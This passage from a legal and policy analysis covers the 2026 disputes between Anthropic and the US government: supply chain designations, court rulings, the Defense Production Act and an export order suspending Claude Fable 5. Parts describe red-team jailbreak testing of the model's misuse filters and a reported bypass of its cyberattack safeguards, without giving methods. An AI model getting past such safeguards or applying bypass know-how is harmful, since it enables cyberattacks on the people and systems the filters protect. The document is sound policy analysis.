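Removing Claude took longer than planned. El Colombiano's *El Pentágono dejó de utilizar las herramientas de Anthropic como Claude*, relaying a BBC report, attributes the delay to Claude's close integration with the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to organise and process intelligence. Military staff kept using Claude during the dispute, including in operations against Iran. A court order in March suspended the broader measures but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and a designation under another law remained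 in force. By October, a spokesperson had told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published the agreement's main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI claims the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against using its technology for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. However, the contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", and its specific limits refer to existing law and policy.

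The first version of the contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with a list of surveillance laws. Critics feared that this left room for lawful forms of mass surveillance. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the wording "left legitimate questions unanswered". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to the Pentagon, and on 2 March OpenAI announced stricter terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on this language but not yet formally signed it.

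| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Willing to drop every restriction except two | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
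| Where the model runs | On classified systems that Anthropic cannot access | In the cloud only, and never on a weapon or other device |
| How the company can enforce its terms | By contract, with no view of prompts | By contract, and through its own filters and security-cleared staff |

On surveillance, the amended terms come close to Anthropic's limit. They go further in one respect, because they cover the deliberate tracking of a single American as well as mass surveillance. They also mention commercially acquired data, which would include the purchased location records in the earlier example. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. But the ban applies only to intentional surveillance. If an analyst searched for a foreign suspect and the model also gathered thousands of Americans' messages,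 the Pentagon could say this was unintentional. Anthropic had specifically warned about that kind of accident.

OpenAI's weapons clause is much weaker than Anthropic's. It does not prohibit OpenAI's model from directing a weapon if Pentagon policy does not require human control of that weapon. OpenAI argues that the contract's restriction to cloud use prevents this, because a fully autonomous weapon would need to run the model on board. The restriction would rule out a drone that carries its own copy of the model, but a model in a data centre might still direct a drone over a reliable data link. OpenAI would then have to rely on its filters or staff to notice such use.

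OpenAI also says that later changes in the law cannot loosen its terms, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published extracts only partly support this. They give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the clause about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The unpublished parts of the contract may resolve this.

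OpenAI has a better argument on enforcement. It keeps full discretion over its safety systems and can update its filters, whereas Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on Claude Gov. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted more technical control by OpenAI than Anthropic had ever had, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic might interfere with a model during an operation. The Pentagon may have cared more about having "all lawful purposes" in the contract, or about how publicly Anthropic had argued against it. Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI's filters work on classified systems, and The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's muddled statements that week raised further doubts about how far it would go for the government.

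Less is public about what Google and xAI accepted. The Pentagon chose Google's Gemini as the first model for GenAI.mil in December 2025, and Hegseth announced the following month that xAI's Grok would join it. His January order required an "any lawful use" clause in such contracts, and he told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Both companies therefore probably accepted the clause, but they may also have negotiated technical safeguards or side conditions, as OpenAI did. More than 100 Google employees wrote to the company's chief scientist in February asking for restrictions like Anthropic's, according to Fortune.

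### What the dispute cost

Most figures for Anthropic's losses come from its own executives' statements to the court. Before the dispute, the company had projected annual public-sector revenue of several hundred million dollars in 2026 and billions within five years. Within days of the February orders, deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, they could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

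That estimate assumed that the ban on defence contractors would stay in place, but the court suspended the ban within a month. Semafor reported that the suspension eased concerns that Anthropic would lose customers beyond its defence contracts. In April, an appeals court declined to lift the remaining designation and described the financial harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic still claims to have lost billions in business, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that in November the company completed one of the largest stock market listings in history. The dispute evidently did serious damage to Anthropic's government business but not to the company as a whole.

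The Pentagon lost a model that its secretary had praised and had to replace it during a war. The missed deadline shows that replacing it was difficult, although no public figures show how much it cost or whether operations suffered. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that contractors had to work out where they used Claude, and that the Pentagon asked some to certify that they did not use it. In a brief to the California court, their trade associations described cancelled contracts and disrupted work.

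The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was withholding from the public. According to news reports cited by the California court, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

### Which commitments changed?

Anthropic agreed to loosen most of its usage policy for the Pentagon. The two sides never signed a new contract, so these concessions may never have taken effect, but they are evidence that a government customer can negotiate away many of a developer's use restrictions without threatening the developer. Anthropic kept the two limits through the ultimatum, the designation and the loss of its military business, though it offered to consider exceptions to them. The final drafts might show whether it would have accepted softer wording in March.

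OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's general clause, then tightened the contract's surveillance terms within three days because of public criticism. The Pentagon agreed to the change, so it was evidently willing to accept some written limits despite insisting on "all lawful uses."

The dispute did not involve a release condition. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, and the court's account of the negotiations mentions no request to skip a safety test, ignore a capability threshold or release a model that Anthropic was holding back. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The company based its objections partly on training and testing, so they resemble a failed evaluation, but it had never published a test that Claude would have to pass before the company would lift either limit.

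The refusals at the CDC came closest to involving a release condition. The court records do not identify the safeguard that caused them, but a disease-control agency could easily trigger filters against biological weapons, which Anthropic's framework requires for its more capable models. If those filters were responsible, the government used the side effects of a required safeguard as evidence that Anthropic was a security risk. Anthropic could still have solved the problem within its framework, which allows exemptions for trusted users. A demand to remove the filters for every military user would have been much harder to reconcile with the framework.

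## What does US law let the government do to a developer that refuses?

US law lets an agency stop buying from a developer that refuses its terms. The law is much less clear on how far the government can go to punish or compel that developer. In 2026 two courts reviewed the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and reached opposite results, largely because two statutes define the risk differently. Neither court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to supply a model, because Hegseth threatened to use the Act but chose the designations instead.

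### The power not to buy

An agency can decline to renew a contract, end it as its terms allow, or choose a competitor. Anthropic did not challenge these powers, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California expressly left them intact, as long as the Pentagon followed procurement law and the Constitution.

Procurement law also lets an agency exclude a company more widely by suspending or debarring it, under rules that normally protect the company's right to be heard. Other contractors then generally cannot give that company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf commercial products. Lin found nothing in the record to explain why ordinary measures like these would not have been enough.

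The First Amendment limits even the government's power to cancel a contract. Courts give the government more leeway as a customer than as a lawmaker, and they weigh the contractor's speech against the agency's interest in getting its work done. But an agency cannot end a contract simply to silence a critic. At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Lin considered it settled law that the government could not.

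This protects a developer's right to express its opinions but does not protect its sales. If the Pentagon had quietly replaced Claude with another model in response to Anthropic's refusal, Anthropic would probably have had no legal case.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed the older statute, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it was concerned that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack through their suppliers. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hegseth invoked both on 3 March 2026.

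Both statutes clearly cover a supplier that hides code in a router so that a foreign intelligence service can copy military messages. An agency that discovers this needs to act fast and may not want to reveal how it found out, so the statutes let officials skip some of the usual protections for contractors. The two statutes differ in which other cases they cover.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
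|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the government may protect | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons or command of forces | Information technology products more generally |
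| Who can use the power | The Pentagon | Any executive agency |
| What the official must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency can postpone in urgent cases |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

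Under § 3252, the defense secretary must first consult procurement officials and put the findings in writing. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Under § 4713, a company has 60 days from notice of its exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

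Neither statute supports everything the government announced in February. Lin found that § 3252 does not let the Pentagon shut a company out of other agencies, or make defence contractors abandon unrelated business with it. The designation under § 4713 is not a ban across the federal government either, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It does affect other companies, because a standard contract clause forbids them to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that those words are unclear. For example, a shipbuilder might design a hull without Claude but still use accounting software that runs on Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

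### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She considered the president's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, and the designation under § 3252.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to establish that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures. If it did, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the speech. Lin had unusually direct evidence of motive. Michael's memo justifying the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one factor that had raised the risk. The president and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei publicly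 refused the Pentagon's terms, and both attacked the company's ideology.

The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this partly because the government also claimed to fear that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract allowed. If that was the danger, signing the contract would not have removed it, so Anthropic's refusal to sign cannot by itself explain the designation. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force.

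Lin held that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. The Fifth Amendment's protection applied because the measures both damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its legal right to compete for government work. With notice, Anthropic could have corrected a basic error in the memo by letter. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it, so it had time to hear Anthropic first.

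Anthropic had several more grounds under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial dealings. Lin read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, so a company does not become an "adversary" by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps: it gave Congress no discussion of less intrusive measures, and its risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of from the intelligence under secretary. Michael produced it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext.

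Anthropic lost its broadest claim, that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that Anthropic had cited a few procurement statutes in passing and had not shown that the president exceeded his constitutional authority. She also ruled for five agencies on one claim because the evidence showed only interim steps, and dismissed the claims against several bodies that had done nothing. These losses made little difference in this case because she found the president's order unlawful as retaliation, but they may matter more in a future one. If a president gave a company notice, avoided insults and cited a documented reason for a similar boycott, this ruling would help the company much less.

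Lin set aside the § 3252 designation, decided that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction, and refused to delay it by a week. The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, objected that she had given too little weight to the military's uncertainty about a critical supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed that a claim of national security should not end judicial review, but argued that the Pentagon must be able to demand more from a company whose product its operations depend on. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude.

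### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic's challenge to the § 4713 designation went less well. In April three judges declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI supplier during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted. This reasoning would apply to every advanced model, since all of them are unpredictable. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

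On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in consolidated petitions Nos. 26-1049 and 26-1162. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. They had to decide whether Anthropic's conduct created a risk that the company would "otherwise manipulate" a product, and whether that phrase requires a bad motive.

Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to a passage from Anthropic's later petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The definition uses the word both for what someone does to a product's design or operation and for the effect on how it functions. Katsas reasoned that the word does not always imply bad intent. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so it arranges the model's design in a way that stops the government from using it for those tasks. In his view, the case depended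 "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

The majority's decision had a thinner factual basis than the government's original case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training, its theoretical ability to push updates, and past refusals by Claude that Anthropic had since resolved.

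Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She applied a common rule for reading statutes, under which a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

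The majority's best argument is that Congress had the 2010 definition available when it wrote the 2018 law, but chose "any person" over "an adversary" and "manipulate" over "subvert". These changes suggest that it wanted a broader power. But Katsas's reading makes the word "maliciously" almost redundant. If any deliberate choice by a supplier about how its product works can count as manipulation, Congress had no need to mention malice.

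The majority's reading also covers a very large number of companies. National Law Review gives the example of a software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying, and could therefore "deny" the government access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that the ruling might even cover a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. That example is weaker because the definition concerns technology products, not staff. The problem is immediate for AI developers, who all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI also kept control of its own filters in its Pentagon contract, and on the majority's reading those filters could meet the definition too.

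An agency must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. This would be an important limit if courts enforced it strictly, but the majority deferred to Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. The court also doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary cancellation on the same grounds would have, and noted that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion.

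### Where the courts really disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between the rulings comes from differences between the statutes. The Associated Press reported that Katsas's opinion expressed "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the law she applied (§ 3252) required hostile intent and the one he applied (§ 4713) did not. The same facts can therefore make a company a supply chain risk under § 4713 but not under § 3252.

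The constitutional disagreement is harder to explain this way. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had taken serious action against it, but found no causal connection between them. It attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of its public advocacy on AI safety.

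The judges drew opposite conclusions from the fact that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei had criticised it in public. The majority took this as evidence that his speech had not caused the designation. Lin concluded that the government had been willing to make a quiet deal once it had punished Anthropic publicly.

Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February partly supports the D.C. Circuit, because it suggests that Anthropic could have prevented the designation by signing, even after months of criticism. But the contract dispute cannot explain some of the measures Lin reviewed, such as the ban on unrelated commercial dealings and the order to civilian agencies. The D.C. Circuit considered only the § 4713 designation, the measure most closely tied to the Pentagon's own purchases. It is possible that the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic's products over the contract alone, and that the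 wider campaign was retaliation.

On due process, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had needed to act at once and could hear Anthropic afterwards. The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Anthropic did get to respond, but it received the formal determination only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued, according to its opening brief (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Vanguard USA, the majority excused the procedural shortfalls as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had rejected that argument in her own case because an official who is firm when he has only part of the information might still change his mind after hearing the rest. Her reasoning is stronger, because the majority's approach makes an official's failure to listen matter less the more firmly he has already made up his mind.

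### The litigation since September

One valid designation was enough to exclude Anthropic from Pentagon work, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the government with most of the practical benefit. On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could be used against every government contractor, and that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's own decisions on due process. In August the D.C. Circuit had held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a technology company, before making its label as a Chinese military company final, and Lin relied on that decision in her ruling.

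Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request, according to Foretek (2026) in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That argument is hard to accept because the definition covers so many suppliers.

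Courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers this one more promising than usual because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), writing two days after the government's response and while the request was undecided, predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they suggest that the court could grant the request.

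In the California case, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. An appeal against the August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's finding of retaliation, the two appeals courts would have given different reasons for the government's action against Anthropic, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to hear the case.

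### The Defense Production Act

The government can use a designation to exclude a company from government work, or the Defense Production Act to compel the company to do such work. Lin saw Hegseth's threat to use the Act as evidence against the designation, since it implied that Claude was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Three days after Hegseth's threat, Trump made a vaguer one, saying he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply, with civil and criminal consequences, if it did not help during the six-month phase-out.

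Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company capable of doing the work to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill them before its other orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Most of these powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

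In a routine use of the Defense Production Act, the Pentagon orders steel plate for a warship and the mill fills that order ahead of others. The mill makes its usual product and gets paid for it. How well the Act fits an AI model depends on what the government wants the developer to do.

The government's easiest case would be to demand the existing Claude Gov without the two contractual limits. Anthropic would not have to change the software, because the limits were only promises by the customer. Lawyers who read the Act broadly can point out that it lets the president require "acceptance" of a contract, and a contract includes its terms. A supplier could defeat the purpose of a compulsory order if it could attach any restriction it liked.

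On a narrower reading, the Act lets the government decide who gets a product first, but not change what the seller offers. The Commerce Department's regulations give this reading some support, because they let a supplier reject a compulsory order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic had included the two limits in its Pentagon terms from the beginning, so it could argue that they were regularly established. The government would reply that the phrase refers to matters such as price and delivery. The regulations also allow the Commerce Department to direct Anthropic to accept the order anyway.

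The government would find it harder to force Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude without those refusals would be a new product. Supporters of a broad reading could answer that the Act covers services needed to develop critical technology, and that Anthropic is capable of training models. They also have a partial precedent from March 2020, when Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it had not made before. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with another company, so this did not settle what the government could do to a manufacturer that refused.

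Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment objection. Anthropic could argue that its engineers express judgments about right and wrong when they train a model, and that the government cannot order them to express different ones. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, after a judge ordered it to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The government withdrew its request when it found another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the argument. The objection is plausible for a model that converses with people, but it would be weaker for one that only sorts satellite images, because a court could treat retraining that model as adjusting a machine.

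Ordering the developer to hand over the weights would avoid much of this objection, since the government could hire someone else to retrain the model. But it would look more like taking property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires fair payment. Congress let the Act's separate power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and the president cannot simply restore it himself. In 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so.

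The Act therefore gives the government a serious argument that it can obtain an existing model on the government's terms, but a much weaker argument that it can make a developer build a different one. A company that tested either argument would face the threat of prosecution, which may be why threatening to use the Act is useful to the government even when the law is uncertain.

### If the government demanded a model that its developer was withholding

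Suppose a developer has trained a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. The developer's safety framework forbids release until outside attackers fail to get around the model's misuse filters, and attackers have just gotten around them. A military agency wants the model immediately, without the filters, for its own operations.

The agency might not need any special power, since a condition that covers only general release would let the developer supply the model to it privately. Even under a stricter condition, the agency could argue that the filters exist to stop criminals, not vetted military staff on a closed network. This is a good argument about misuse, but it doesn't address the risk that the model will attack systems it wasn't ordered to attack, which is as serious on a military network as anywhere else.

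If the developer still refuses, the agency can cancel its other contracts. The release condition gives the developer no legal protection against this.

A designation under § 3252 would probably fail if courts follow Lin, because openly declining to sell a model is not secret sabotage. The Pentagon would have to argue that the refusal made the developer likely to subvert the older models it had already supplied, and Lin rejected that kind of inference when the government used it against Anthropic.

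Under § 4713, a developer could run a greater legal risk by offering an agency a safeguarded model than by offering none. If it withholds the new model completely, it has supplied no product whose design it could manipulate, although refusals in its older models might still expose it. If it offers the model with the filters its framework requires, those filters restrict what the agency can do, and on Katsas's reading that can be enough to expose it. Henderson's reading would avoid this result, because safeguards that a developer installs openly and in good faith are neither subversive nor deceptive.

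The First Amendment would protect the developer's public explanation of its refusal, but probably not the refusal itself. Officials who had read Lin's opinion would know to leave complaints about the press out of their memos and discuss only the missing capability. The developer would then struggle to prove retaliation.

The Defense Production Act would be the most direct threat. The agency would be ordering a model that already exists, so the developer could not easily claim to be unable to supply it. The developer's best defence might be another exception in the Commerce Department's regulations, which lets a supplier reject an order for something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. A model that only the developer's staff have used seems to qualify. But the developer's argument for the exception becomes weaker once it gives the model to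 a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and the Commerce Department could override the exception anyway.

Complying might even be safer for the developer than refusing. The Act shields companies from damages and penalties for acts that result from obeying an order under it, so the developer could probably avoid a fine for breaking its own framework. It could also tell the public that it had no choice, which would give it another reason not to fight too hard. If it did go to court, test results recorded before the demand could show that the model was unready for anyone, including the military, and that waiting for better safeguards was a less drastic option than compulsion. The D.C. Circuit's deference to Hegseth suggests that a court might still let the agency decide how long it could wait.

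## Can a government stop a release that the developer's evaluations had cleared?

The US government did this in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export rules to restrict who could use it, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic added a filter. Lawyers doubt that export law authorizes such an order, but it still worked. Within two weeks of the order, OpenAI agreed to hold back its next models at the government's request.

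### What testing had shown before the launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released the filtered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. Anthropic's policy had no cyberattack threshold, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on how well its safeguards worked.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model on the market.

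Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the model's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who only just gets past such a filter is therefore unlikely to get a harmful answer, and would have to get further past it to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch, and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. It also warned at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Its standard was that serious misuse should be difficult and quick to detect, not that every bypass would fail.

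### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, whether inside the United States or abroad. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship, and Anthropic may not know the many people who use Claude through software other companies have built on it. It therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a customer guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular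 frontier model.

The government was concerned that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so its warning carried some weight. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports former White House AI czar David Sacks's account that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks considered the bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon work.

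Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. It said the bypass had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

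The government could reasonably worry that the same bypass would work on more dangerous requests than the ones Amazon had tried. An export lawyer makes this case in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that the cautious course is to suspend access first and settle the technical merits later. Steptoe reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, also sided with the administration. But the suspension also hurt security. A group of security leaders led by Alex Stamos complained in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

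The disagreement is about whether the bypass unlocked anything that only a model of this class could do. Anthropic says it did not. The remedy fits that account, because the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a filter against the particular behaviour in Amazon's report. A bypass that exposed the model's full abilities would have needed a much larger repair. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not publicly confirmed this, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models.

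It is also unclear how much testing influenced the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said CAISI makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer found that CAISI had been only peripherally involved. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. CAISI's unpublished results would help show which account is more accurate.

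### How export rules can reach a hosted model

Export law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company in Texas shows controlled technical designs to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India and may require a licence. Lawyers call it a deemed export. The Commerce Department applied the same idea to Fable 5, treating a foreigner's access to the model as a transfer of the technology.

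The Commerce Department imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has sent many such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

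The main legal difficulty with using export controls is that users of a hosted model receive only its answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

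The government has two plausible replies. The first is that access can leak some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. The second reply is that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. This is the better argument, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such items. The argument would also justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters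 were failing, which was the point in dispute.

The order was easier to justify for employees who could handle the weights. But enforcing it against them could have been self-defeating, because they might have included the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Lawyers disagree about how weak the order was. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and more plausible than the Pentagon's supply chain designation. The Harvard essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Mayer Brown found it most unusual that the department used country-specific grounds to restrict every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* also treats the order's breadth as unprecedented, but not the use of a private letter.

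A developer that receives such a letter has very few procedural protections. The department does not have to warn the company, consult the public or publish its reasons. Kessler said that the department did not need an interagency review either, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. The export statute also exempts most of these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic used for several of its winning arguments against the Pentagon in California.

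Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for. A government can therefore stop a release on a weak legal theory if the developer needs its product back sooner than a court is likely to rule.

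### What Anthropic agreed to

The government first eased the controls on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the heavily filtered Fable 5, but it returned first because the government could approve each organisation that used it, while Fable 5 was open to anyone and depended on its filters. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported.

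On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced the following measures.

| Measure | What Anthropic said it had done or would do |
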